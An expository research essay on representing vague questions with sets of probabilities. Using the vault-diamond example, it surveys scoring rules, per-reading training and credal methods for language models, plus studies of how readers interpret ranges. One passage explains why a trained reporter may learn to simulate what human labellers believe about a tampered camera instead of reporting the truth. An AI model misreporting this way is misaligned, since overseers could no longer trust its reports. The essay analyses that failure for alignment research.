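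The range [0, 1] shows why. A person who believes this range must expect it to score at least as well as the report 0.65 under every probability in the range, including 0.65. A person who believes exactly 0.65 must expect the report 0.65 to score at least as well as [0, 1]. So at a probability of 0.65, the two reports have the same expected score, and the same argument works for every other probability. The report [0, 1] has one fixed score for yes and another for no, so its expected score is a straight line when plotted against the probability. The expected score for honest single forecasts must then follow the same line. But under a strictly proper rule it would be a curve, as it is for the Brier score, where the expected loss is p(1 − p).

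Their solution has the decision-maker turn the set into a single recommendation using an aggregation rule, such as the average or the worst case. If she announces a fixed rule beforehand, sets that lead to the same act still get the same score. Singh and colleagues prove that truthful reporting can't be strictly best under any fixed rule that is Pareto-efficient, meaning that it respects every preference shared by all the functions in the set. So she announces only how likely she is to use each rule, and draws one at random after receiving the report.

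For one yes/no question, the scorer might draw a weight λ between 0 and 1, calculate λ times the upper probability plus (1 − λ) times the lower one, and apply the Brier score to this weighted average. For a report of [0.5, 0.8], the average is 0.5 if λ is 0, 0.6 if λ is 1/3 and 0.8 if λ is 1. A forecaster who believes [0.5, 0.8] evaluates each draw by applying the same weight to the two ends of that belief, so the report should produce 0.6 if λ is 1/3 and 0.65 if λ is 1/2. Since any weight might be drawn, only a report of [0.5, 0.8] is right for all of them.

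The theorem's two main conditions are that every weight is possible and that each probability has a unique best act. For the acts to identify the probabilities, different probabilities must also have different best acts. The overseer's four options for the vault don't meet this last requirement, because approving the plan is best at both 0.7 and 0.8. Acts that consist of naming a number, scored by Brier loss, do meet it.

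Even then, the rule recovers a set only up to its convex hull, because Singh and colleagues count two sets with the same hull as the same belief. The rule therefore can't distinguish the pair {0.5, 0.8} for the two readings of "diamond" from the whole interval from 0.5 to 0.8, and it doesn't preserve which probability belongs to which reading.

Training raises a further problem. The rule works on forecasters who let the decision-maker's weight determine how they evaluate their own prospects, but a network trained in the ordinary way just lowers its average loss on the labels it receives. If 65% of the labels for some group of examples are yes, then the best number is 0.65 for every λ, and the network can output 0.65 for every λ only by moving both ends of its range there. Ordinary training with this score would therefore shrink the range to a point. Singh and colleagues leave applications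 to machine learning for future research.

### One label for each reading

All these difficulties come from scoring several numbers against one outcome, which is unavoidable when the numbers represent ignorance. If two accounts of a faulty sensor give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 that the gem is intact, opening the vault will still give only one outcome to score them against.

When the numbers come from different readings, opening the vault produces an answer for each of them. If it contains powder, "the diamond's material is in the vault" is true and "an intact gem of that description is in the vault" is false. A trainer can therefore give the reporter two outputs, a for Reading A and b for Reading B, and score each against its own answer. In the powder case, the total loss is

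(1 − a)² + (0 − b)²

The Brier score is strictly proper for each output, so the expected total score is lowest only when each output equals the reporter's actual probability for its claim. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern a set of probabilities for one claim. Here the reporter gives single probabilities for two different claims, and the set is just a way of presenting them together.

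Suppose the training data include many vaults that plainly contain powder. The trainer asks people whether the diamond is in the vault, and half of them use each reading. A reporter with one output q then has an average loss of 0.5(1 − q)² + 0.5q² on these examples, which is lowest at q = 0.5. It learns the same answer for a covered coin, and no amount of extra training will separate the two cases. The output reflects how people split between the readings, so if 70% had used Reading A, it would have settled at 0.7 for the same vaults.

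When the reporter has two outputs, the label is always yes for Reading A and always no for Reading B, so the outputs reach 1 and 0 with no remaining loss. For the coin, the two readings always have the same label, and both outputs settle at 0.5.

| Case | One output, labels split equally | Output for Reading A | Output for Reading B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered coin, "heads" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vault that contains powder | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
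| First vault, before anyone opens it | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Worst-case training still gives a single output of 0.5 for the powder. In this method, the trainer treats the two readings as two groups, in the style of Fröhlich and Williamson, and minimises the larger of the two groups' losses.

The trainer also has to decide in advance which output corresponds to which reading. If she leaves two outputs unassigned and scores only the one closer to each label, as under the better-end rule, the reporter can output 0 and 1 for every question, including the covered coin, and never incur a loss.

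Separate labels for each reading would also make the randomised rule usable in training. Suppose the trainer takes the label from Reading A with probability λ and from Reading B otherwise, and scores λa + (1 − λ)b. For the first vault, the label is then yes with probability 0.8λ + 0.5(1 − λ). If λ varies, the best outputs are a = 0.8 and b = 0.5. But with these labels, it would be simpler to train the two outputs directly.

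When readings cross, scoring each one separately misses the probability that they disagree. In the vault that might hold a perfect copy, the reporter would learn to give 0.7 for both readings, and neither number would show that the readings disagree with probability 0.4. The trainer can recover this by having the reporter give probabilities for the four possible patterns of answers (yes on both readings, yes on A only, yes on B only and no on both). The version of the Brier score for several options is also strictly proper, and the yes, no and indeterminate masses follow directly from the four probabilities. This requires labels on both readings for the same vault, so it isn't enough to ask half of the labellers about A and the other half about B.

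A critic could fairly object that this avoids the original problem, since "Is the diamond in the vault?" never gets a score of its own. Training only teaches the reporter to answer the question under each reading in its list, and the list itself has to be justified separately.

### Where the labels run out

The first practical difficulty is that someone has to write down each reading and label examples by it. Labellers must follow a definition even where they would naturally use the word differently, and the work grows with the number of readings. A single height measurement settles whether someone is "tall" under every cut-off, but each reading of "harm" might need its own trained labellers.

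Ordinary data may also contain very few cases where the readings disagree. Suppose powder turns up in one training vault out of 10,000. If the output for Reading B copies the one for Reading A, it gets that vault wrong and its average loss rises by only 0.0001. Training would do little to correct the mistake, even though the second output exists to handle cases like this one. The trainer would have to look for such cases or construct them.

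A reading can also turn out to be vague itself. For example, "the diamond's material" doesn't settle what to say if someone replaces the carbon atoms one at a time over many years. Labellers who all follow Reading A may then disagree, and the output for Reading A will settle somewhere in the middle, as the single output did for powder. Persistent disagreement among careful labellers with full information is a reason to split the reading in two. But this works only after such a case has appeared. If a reporter meets a new kind of case in use, it will still produce a number for each old reading, and those numbers may give no sign that the list of readings is out of date.

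The most serious limit is that a strictly proper score rewards predicting the label, which is what a person believed about the vault. Labelling each reading separately therefore doesn't remove the human simulator's advantage over the direct translator. Suppose a thief has taken the gem in 4% of the training vaults and tampered with the camera so well that the labellers answer yes on both readings. The translator's correct answers for these vaults then add 0.04 to its average loss on each reading, while the simulator's answers add nothing to its own.

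## Getting sets from language models

Researchers already obtain sets of probabilities from language models without labelling examples separately for each reading. They ask a model to state a range, compare several versions of the model, reword the question more clearly, or train the model on disagreements between human labellers. Each method can produce a set such as {0.5, 0.8}, but the spread comes from a different source in each, and most of these sources have little to do with what a question's words mean.

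*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way of interpreting such sets in machine learning. The randomness within each probability function represents aleatoric uncertainty, which more data could not remove. The size of the set represents epistemic uncertainty, or limited knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. By this convention, the set should be narrow when the model's information already establishes that the vault contains powder, because there is nothing left to learn. But a set with one function for each reading is widest for the powder, where the report is {0, 1}.

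### Asking for a lower and an upper probability

The simplest method is to ask the model for a set of probabilities. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, did this with the 2025 language models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of their example questions is which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, with England, Wales, the United Kingdom and India as the options. Several answers are defensible because England and Wales hosted it together and both are part of the United Kingdom.

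Their betting prompt follows de Finetti. The model assigns a price to a ticket on each answer, which pays $1 if that answer is correct. The prices must add up to $1, and a program repeats the request until they do. The prompt includes an instruction to allow for reasonable alternative interpretations of the question. The program then calculates the entropy of the prices, a measure of spread that is 0 if all the money is on one answer and 1 bit if it is split evenly between two.

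In their range prompt, they ask the model for a lower and an upper probability that each answer is correct. The lower is "the smallest probability you consider plausible", and the upper is "the largest probability you consider defensible". The lower probabilities must add up to at most 1. The prompt doesn't mention interpretations.

Yang and colleagues use the betting prices to detect ambiguity and the width of the ranges to measure ignorance, following the usual convention. For the opened vault, the betting prompt should produce prices of 0.5 for both "yes" and "no", and the range prompt should produce a narrow range around 0.5. A fair coin under a hand should produce the same results, so the two measurements together don't distinguish the powder from the coin.

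The model might not follow the convention. Someone who knows about the powder can defend a probability of 1 on Reading A (the diamond's material) and 0 on Reading B (an intact gem), so a range from 0 to 1 is a fair answer to the range prompt as worded. But a model with no information about what was in the vault could also give that range. To tell these cases apart, the overseer would need to know which readings, if any, produced the two ends of the range.

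Yang and colleagues tested whether the two measurements respond to different things. They gave GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, up to 80 examples of words and their coded versions and asked it to encode a new word. The code moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then shifted the whole word by one position. To add noise, they randomly lowercased letters in the examples, with a probability they raised from 0 to 0.5. They ignored case when marking the answers.

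With 80 examples, the spread of the betting prices grew roughly in proportion to the noise, while the width of the ranges barely changed. With the noise fixed at 0.25, the width fell along with the model's error rate as examples were added. An ordinary confidence score stayed too low even as errors became rarer.

This is good evidence that the width responds to missing information and not to random noise. We learn little from it about vague words, because a randomly lower-case letter is more like a coin toss than like powder. Yang and colleagues call the probability of a lower-case letter "ambiguity noise", but one can describe the task completely without deciding what any word means.

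They then used two collections of real questions, AmbigQA and MAQA, in which some questions have several correct answers. The betting prices identified these questions better than the other three methods they compared. Asking the model directly how likely a question was to be ambiguous worked less well on MAQA.

To test the ranges, they checked whether wider ranges predicted wrong answers, using only questions with a single correct answer. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and from the unambiguous parts of the other two collections. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

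| Questions | GPT-5, range width | GPT-5, stated confidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, range width | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| MAQA, unambiguous | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| AmbigQA, unambiguous | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The ranges helped with Gemini and made almost no difference with GPT-5. Each result comes from five runs on 200 questions, so small differences between results are weak evidence.

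For ambiguous questions, they compared the width with the distance between the model's answers and a distribution of answers estimated from a large body of text. The ranges tracked this distance better than the other methods did. By the usual convention, this is a success, because the width should measure how much information the model lacks. But a width that measured only missing information would be close to zero for the powder.

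Yang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They assume that the model's stated uncertainty is roughly rational and that the model interprets the prompts correctly. If a model doesn't recognise an alternative answer, its prices can't reveal the ambiguity. They also tested mainly question answering, not tasks such as translation.

For open questions, their method first has the model list every answer that could be correct under a reasonable interpretation. This step comes close to producing a set of readings, but the program keeps only the answers, so nobody can later tell which reading of "hosted" or "country" made "Wales" correct.

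### Comparing several versions of a model

A developer can also get a set by training several versions of a model and seeing how far they disagree. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) trained five adapters for each of three fairly small models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The adapters learned the same task but differed in size, learning rate, random starting point and sample of training examples.

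Each adapter gives every possible answer a probability. An answer's lower probability is the smallest of its five values, and its upper probability is the largest. The system then applies interval dominance to these ranges. If only one answer remains, the system commits to it. Otherwise, it returns all the remaining answers. For example, if the five adapters give answer X between 0.55 and 0.8 and answer Y between 0.1 and 0.4, the system commits to X. If one adapter had given Y 0.6, the system would have returned both.

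On the multiple-choice tests OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, the systems committed to an answer on 73–91% of questions, and 89–98% of these answers were correct. The sets contained 1.1 to 1.5 options on average and included the correct one 89–98% of the time. Manchingal and colleagues also sorted the answers into 30 groups by confidence, and observed accuracy fell within the predicted interval in 24 groups. Most of the failures were in the most confident groups, where the five adapters agreed slightly too much.

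For free-form answers, the system generates several completions and uses the adapters to identify which ones mean the same thing. It then applies the rule to meanings instead of exact wording. If an adapter gives some probability to completions the system didn't generate, that probability is added to the upper bound of every meaning, which makes the system more cautious.

The researchers then gave the systems misleading evidence. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, replacing the passage with a wrong one cut the commitment rate from 31–48% to 4–8%. In the multiple-choice setting, replacing the supporting fact cut the rate from 87–92% to 65–71%. The rule needed no adjustment for this, whereas most of the rival methods need a threshold set in advance. With Qwen, however, a standard measure of disagreement among the same five adapters detected corrupted input better than the credal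 bounds did.

In these experiments, a wide interval means that the adapters learned different things from the same data, but sometimes they differ only in formatting. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with passages, one adapter wrote its answers in lower case while the others used capitals. This made the intervals for the first token (the first word or piece of a word) so wide that the system almost never committed at that stage, although the adapters often agreed about the answer. Grouping the answers by meaning helped, and the system was then usually right when it committed, but it still tended not to commit when the adapters formatted their answers differently.

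If the training data include powder, and half of the labels follow each reading of "diamond", all five adapters learn to output a probability near 0.5, just as a reporter with a single output did. Their outputs form a narrow interval around 0.5, the same interval they give for the covered coin.

The result may differ if the training data contain no powder. The adapters would then have to apply the word "diamond" to a new case, and one might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.2. The interval would be wide for nearly the right reason, since the adapters would give different answers about a case that past usage leaves open. Manchingal and colleagues describe the five adapters as a test of how much the predictions depend on training choices that the data don't settle. Some of those choices could amount to accidental precisifications.

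But nothing restricts the adapters to admissible readings. An adapter may treat the powder as the diamond in one question and not in the next, and its answers aren't labeled with the reading it used. Equally wide intervals also appear when the adapters lack factual information. Keeping only the minimum and maximum probabilities makes these cases harder to distinguish, because different sets can have the same bounds.

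Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that five adapters are too few to cover the plausible ways of fine-tuning a model, so the intervals tend to be too narrow. Adding adapters can only widen the intervals. All five adapters share one underlying model and can all reproduce an error it has learned. Running five takes five times as much computation as running one. The tests covered only short answers.

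A developer could change the design to handle vague words by training each adapter on labels for a different reading. This would be another way to get one output per reading.

### Asking under each reading

A model can often answer a clearer version of a vague question without special training. Bairu Hou and colleagues use this ability in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2024). According to *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes several clarifications of a question, each of which resolves the ambiguity differently. It then answers the question under each clarification, and the method averages the resulting probabilities.

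The method estimates ambiguity by comparing two entropies. Let p_s be the probability of "yes" under clarification s, let w(s) be the weight of that clarification, and let H(p) be the entropy of a yes/no answer with probability p. The ambiguity score is

H(Σ_s w(s) · p_s) − Σ_s w(s) · H(p_s)

The first term measures the uncertainty in the averaged answer. The second is the average uncertainty that remains once the wording is clear, so the difference is the part that comes from the wording. With equal weights on the two readings of "diamond", the method would produce these results:

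| Case | Reading A | Reading B | Average | Ambiguity score, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered coin, "heads" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Opened vault with powder | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First vault, unopened | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Vault that may hold a perfect copy | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The score separates the powder from the coin, although their averages are the same. But like the width of an interval, it misses the ambiguity in the last vault, where the readings cross.

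The score also depends on the weights, which come from how often the model writes each clarification. If nine out of ten clarifications follow Reading A, the average for the powder rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the score falls from 1 bit to 0.47.

A developer can avoid the need for weights by stopping the method before it averages. At that point, it already has a probability for each clarification, paired with the clarification's text. For the first vault, these are "the diamond's material: 0.8" and "an intact gem: 0.5", which together are the labelled set. Repeating a clarification changes the average but not the set. If the developer uses the same list of clarifications for several questions, the method gives a probability for each question on each reading. The probabilities for each reading form a probability function if they are coherent.

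The newer methods haven't taken this route. Nahum and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Nassim Walha and colleagues, which also averages over clarifications but allows other measures of spread. Nahum and colleagues' own method doesn't use the answers. It groups clarifications that mean the same thing, estimates how likely each meaning is, and calculates the entropy of the meanings.

A model's answers are an unreliable measure of ambiguity. A model that can answer correctly on only one reading may repeat that answer for the others, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two wordings of the same reading differently, which suggests ambiguity that isn't there. And some questions are ambiguous even though their readings share an answer. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could be about height to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but both measures may pick out the same building.

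On three ambiguity benchmarks, dropping the answers raised the average AUROC from 60.85 to 63.34, where 50 is guessing, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Detection remains weak, though. An overseer who wants a set can't drop the answers, because the set consists of the answers under each reading. The criticisms still matter for her, since a model that answers two wordings of Reading B differently would make the set look wider than it should.

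*Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) uses prompts that come closer to the right format for yes/no questions. The model first gives at least three distinct interpretations of a question. For each one, it then repeats the interpretation, states the most relevant facts and answers yes or no. If the prompt includes the facts about the powder, this could produce {0, 1} with labels. But because the prompt requires at least three interpretations, the model will give three even for "Did the coin land heads?", and a yes or no can't express the 0.8 and 0.5 for the unopened vault.

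### What makes a clarification valid

Any method that relies on clarifications needs a way to reject bad ones. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) proposes three requirements and illustrates them with the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?". The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film.

A clarification must have only one answer, and that answer must be among the correct answers to the original question, so a question about who voiced Mowgli doesn't qualify. Two clarifications with the same answer count as equivalent. Tang and colleagues prove that if every correct answer has at least one valid clarification, the correct answers and the groups of equivalent clarifications match one to one.

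The CircleClar method has a language model list possible answers to a question, write a clarification of the question for each answer, and then answer each clarified question several times. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again in response to the matching clarified question. CircleClar recovered the set of answers better than any rival method in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

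They also distinguish a question's ambiguity from the part of that ambiguity a particular model can use. A model with no information about the 1967 film can find only one answer. In their tests, larger models found more of the possible answers, but even the strongest found far fewer than existed. A reporter could fail in the same way if it represented only one sense of "diamond". A single number from such a reporter would not rule out other readings.

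The requirements work well for names and dates but less well for borderline yes/no questions. If the vault contains powder, both "yes" and "no" are acceptable answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?". Taken literally, the second requirement then allows every clear yes/no question as a clarification. For example, "Is there carbon in the vault?" has the answer "yes", so it counts as valid, although it isn't an admissible reading of the original question.

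The third requirement merges readings that an overseer needs to keep apart. For a man 181 centimetres tall, every cut-off for "tall" between 175 and 181 gives the same answer, so these cut-offs form one group. For a man of 178 centimetres, they give different answers, so the group splits. Grouping by answer is enough to show which answers are possible to a single question, but a reading has to apply to every question at once.

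All these benchmarks test ambiguity, not vagueness. Fine distinguished the two, and *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox* (2017) also stresses the distinction. Someone who asks about the snake usually has a film in mind, and each film has a definite cast. AmbigQA and the database questions in AMBROSIA are useful for testing whether a model identifies several complete meanings, but not whether it can handle a word whose meaning leaves some cases unsettled.

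### What annotators disagree about

Human annotators might provide readings without anyone having to write them down. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) treats vagueness as a problem of combining competing assignments of truth-values to sentences. It argues that the only solutions meeting certain undemanding conditions are supervaluationism and the related view subvaluationism, which counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one reading. If each annotator consistently followed one admissible reading, a trainer could treat each annotator's answers as one assignment of truth-values.

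*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) uses both sets and annotator disagreement, but for separate purposes. A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and derives its final label from them. Here, five prediction heads (separate output parts of the network) each estimate the probability of every concept, and the smallest and largest estimates for a concept form its interval. Another output, trained on annotator disagreement, gives a single score for how ambiguous the text is.

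On CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, this ambiguity score correlated at up to 0.785 with the share of annotators who marked a concept "unknown". The best rival method reached 0.356. Disagreement among the heads correlated at about 0.3 with the model's errors. When the researchers removed the ambiguity output, the correlation with "unknown" labels fell to 0.356, while the correlation with errors barely changed.

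These results support their claim that the two signals measure different things. They also show that the interval doesn't reflect disagreement among the annotators. If five heads all output 0.5, the interval is narrow even for a review on which people are evenly split, because the split appears only in the separate score. That score doesn't show which people used which reading.

The "unknown" labels also make it unclear what the annotators' responses measured. Annotators marked noise level as unknown about three times as often as food quality (75% against 25%), probably because many reviews never mention noise. Someone who visited the restaurant could find out how noisy it was, so the information is missing but the noise level isn't indeterminate. If all the annotators mark a concept "unknown", they also agree with each other.

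Other work assumes that disagreement is error. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) examines a special case in which every yes/no question has one true answer and each annotator independently gets it wrong with some fixed probability of at most 0.5. The size of the credal set is then the largest disagreement rate between any two annotators. For example, two annotators with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 0.1·0.8 + 0.2·0.9 = 0.26.

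This model can be used to detect when annotators are following different readings. Two annotators who err independently in this way disagree at most half the time, however careless they are. If one follows Reading A and the other Reading B, they disagree about every vault that contains powder, which rules out the error model. A trainer who looked only at the overall disagreement rate would miss this. If 30% of the vaults contain powder, the two disagree in 30% of cases overall, which modest error rates could easily explain.

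Hard cases are a third possible cause of disagreement, where the question has an answer but some annotators lack the facts or the skill to find it. A developer can distinguish the causes by changing the conditions under which people label:

| Change | Careless errors | Missing facts | Different readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people label the case again | answers change at random | disagreement may remain | disagreement remains if each person keeps to a reading |
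| Everyone gets all the facts | disagreement remains | disagreement shrinks | disagreement remains |
| Everyone gets the same definition | disagreement remains | disagreement remains | disagreement disappears |

Real annotators won't fit the table perfectly. An annotator with no settled reading may answer the same borderline question differently on different days. A forced choice can also divide annotators when nothing is vague. *Explaining vague language* (2024) points out that a square is a clear case of both a rectangle and a rhombus. Annotators who have to pick one of the two words may split evenly, although both answers are true.

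Annotator disagreement can lead a developer to possible readings, but it isn't itself a set of readings. Few systems are designed to keep even the disagreement. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) observes that the credal predictors proposed so far in deep learning assume precise labels. To recover readings, a trainer would need to keep each annotator's answers separate and find groups of annotators who put the boundary in the same place across many cases. Averaging the labels into a figure such as 60% discards that pattern before training starts.

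### A test on borderline cases

None of these studies tests a set with one probability function for each precisification on questions that stay borderline when all the facts are known. Clarification methods that stop before averaging are the most promising, since they already attach each answer to a reading. Training a separate adapter for each reading could also work, as could a range prompt that asked for probabilities under every reading. For now, stated ranges and disagreement among adapters mainly track what a model has or hasn't learned.

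A test needs questions for which the correct set is known. Fine's invented word "nice" provides them because its meaning consists of just two rules, that numbers above 15 are nice and that numbers below 13 are not. The experimenter could ask whether 14 is nice, or whether a number drawn at random from 11 to 18 is nice. Half of the prompts would add a rule that numbers above 13 are nice and all others are not.

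| What the model knows about the number | Correct report with the two original rules | Correct report with the added rule |
|---|---|---|
| It is 14 | 0 on some readings, 1 on others | 1 |
| It is equally likely to be any number from 11 to 18 | from 0.375 to 0.75 | 0.625 |

The figures in the bottom row come from counting. The numbers 16, 17 and 18 are nice on every reading, which gives 3/8. Including the open cases 13, 14 and 15 gives 6/8. With the added rule, the five numbers from 14 to 18 are nice.

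If the set represents readings, adding the rule should reduce it to a single value in both rows, and revealing that the number is 14 without adding the rule should widen it to {0, 1}. If the set measures ignorance, it should stay narrow in all four cells, because the prompt gives either the number or its exact distribution, and should widen only if the prompt omits that distribution. The experimenter should include prompts that omit the distribution, and the covered coin, to catch a model that invents readings for every question.

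The same design should then work with ordinary words. *Explaining vague language* describes a speaker who knows Gloria's exact height and is still unsure whether she counts as tall. Test questions could also state a person's exact height, so that any remaining spread can't be due to a missing measurement. For these words, the experimenter would have to estimate the admissible readings from people given the same facts, and careful people may disagree about where the range ends.

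The test should also check that each reading is coherent across questions and related words. *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (2023) requires the same of admissible precisifications. On any reading where a woman of 172 centimetres is tall, a woman of 174 centimetres must be tall too, and neither may be short. A model that gave {0, 1} for each woman separately could still break this rule. The experimenter can find such failures only by asking many questions under the same named reading and comparing the answers.

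## Whether overseers can read and check a set

A correct set is useful only if the overseer understands it and can tell when it is misleading. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) lists the usual ways to state an uncertainty: an exact value, a range, a phrase such as "not very likely", or a combination. Psychologists have tested these formats, often with climate forecasts and intelligence reports. The formats don't include a set with a named reading for each number, so the evidence about how people would understand one is indirect.

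### What readers make of a range

If the overseer receives the report "50–80%" for the first vault, she can't tell from it that only 50% and 80% correspond to readings of "diamond", so she has to guess how the possibilities are spread across the range.

Three studies in *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that people vary widely in how they picture the distribution behind a numerical range, whether the range is for a probability or an outcome. People who were better with numbers more often pictured a bell shape, with the middle values most likely. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, highly numerate participants were instead more likely to treat all the values as about equally likely. Both pictures are wrong for the vault, because they put most of the weight on values that belong to neither reading. Dieckmann and colleagues also found that simple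 graphics made people's interpretations more alike, though a graphic for the vault would need two separate marks instead of a bar.

Readers may also reduce a range to its midpoint. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* (Smithson, 2015) reanalysed data from 24 countries on how laypeople interpret reports by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Participants read sentences containing phrases such as "very likely" and gave the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the IPCC meant. About 75% of the best estimates were within 0.05 of the midpoint of the person's own range. This suggests that many people would reduce a printed range of "50–80%" to 65%, although the study didn't test that directly. Smithson points out that the most reasonable single estimate depends on how the range came about, which a bare range doesn't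 show.

Readers' motivations and worldviews also affect how they picture the distribution behind an ambiguous range, even after controlling for numeracy and fluid intelligence, according to two studies reported in *Seeing what you want to see*. An overseer who wanted to approve a plan might therefore treat "50–80%" as nearly 80%. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, which is a reason to print that interpretation beside the numbers.

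Stating a range needn't damage trust. *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* (University of Cambridge, 2020) describes experiments, including one on the BBC News website, in which numerical ranges conveyed uncertainty and readers still trusted the data and its sources. However, Smithson cites evidence from Yaniv and Foster that people tend to prefer narrow but inaccurate ranges to wide but accurate ones. An overseer with that preference would favour a reporter that left out one of the readings.

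### Two numbers that look like a disagreement

The report "80% on Reading A, 50% on Reading B" shows the overseer where each number comes from, but it can look like two experts disagreeing. In 2015, Smithson knew of no experiment in which people were told that a probability was "either 0.2 or 0.5". The nearest evidence comes from studies of conflicting sources.

*Conflict and Ambiguity* (Smithson, 2013) reports a study in which North American adults compared two pairs of experts. In the first pair, both experts predicted that the average global temperature would rise by 2–6 degrees by 2040. In the second, one expert predicted 2 degrees and the other 6. Some participants saw the same numbers as predictions about the Australian dollar, which made no significant difference. Of the 395 people with trustworthy data, 84% saw more conflict in the second pair, and 60% said that this pair made them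 more uncertain.

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found in three earlier studies that people generally preferred sources that were vague but agreed over sources that conflicted, and considered the conflicting sources less credible. When the outcome was bad, preferences split almost evenly. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2025) found that people's attitudes to conflict depend on which options they compare. When people chose between a low certain payment and an uncertain one, they treated two sources that gave chances of 25% and 75% much like a range from 25% to 75%. When they chose directly between the two kinds of uncertainty, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting sources.

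These findings suggest that a report should present its numbers as one reporter's answers to two questions, not as two opinions. But the experiments are about ignorance rather than indeterminacy. If one expert predicts 2 degrees and another predicts 6, at least one of them is wrong, whereas 80% and 50% can both be right for the vault.

*Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* comes closer to the case of the powder. Participants play the curator of a gallery with room for only one of two collections of 20 artworks each. Pairs of experts examine the works for forgeries and wrong attributions, and participants choose a collection and estimate how many of its works are genuine. Their uncertainty is still due to ignorance, since a painting is a forgery or it isn't, whatever the experts establish. To study indeterminacy, researchers could include genuine paintings that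 restorers have almost entirely repainted, and tell participants exactly how much original paint is left.

Smithson's 2015 paper suggests a way to measure the response. Suppose participants see 100 results: 45 favourable, 15 unfavourable and 40 unclear. The share of favourable results then lies between 0.45 and 0.85, with a midpoint of 0.65, but someone who ignores the unclear ones will say 45/60, or 0.75. His examples of unclear results include inconclusive medical tests, where the patient's condition is a settled fact. The same design could use borderline results instead, to show whether people drop them, count them as halves or keep them separate.

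### Phrases, rounding and confidence levels

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts often express probabilities in words instead of numbers. In recent IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of 66–100%. According to Smithson, the original study of the 24-country data found that laypeople interpreted such phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range in the sentence reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

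Describing a probability in words can also mislead a decision-maker. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the probability that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were favourable (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

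Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are made as coarse as such phrases. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins, rounded each forecast to the middle of its bin and recalculated the Brier scores, which are higher for worse forecasts. Seven bins match the usual number of intelligence phrases, and three match low, moderate and high confidence. Two bins match expressions such as "we judge", which imply only that something is likely to be true. The table gives the median increase in the Brier score. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year.

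| Number of bins | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 141.7% |

This is strong evidence against rounding, but only for uncertainty that comes from ignorance, because the organisers required questions precise enough for judges to record an outcome. For the vault, it supports keeping the exact values of 0.8 and 0.5 within their readings, but not replacing both with 0.65. Friedman and colleagues say that a single value should represent uncertainty about a probability. That is reasonable when the range expresses ignorance, but not when it comes from two readings of the question.

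Language models and people can also attach different probabilities to the same words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 probability expressions into numbers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave "possible" an average of about 51%, compared with about 37% in earlier studies of people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, also found that models and people attach substantially different numbers to such words. If the question of whether the diamond is in the vault is already vague, a reporter that answers "possibly" therefore adds a second vague word.

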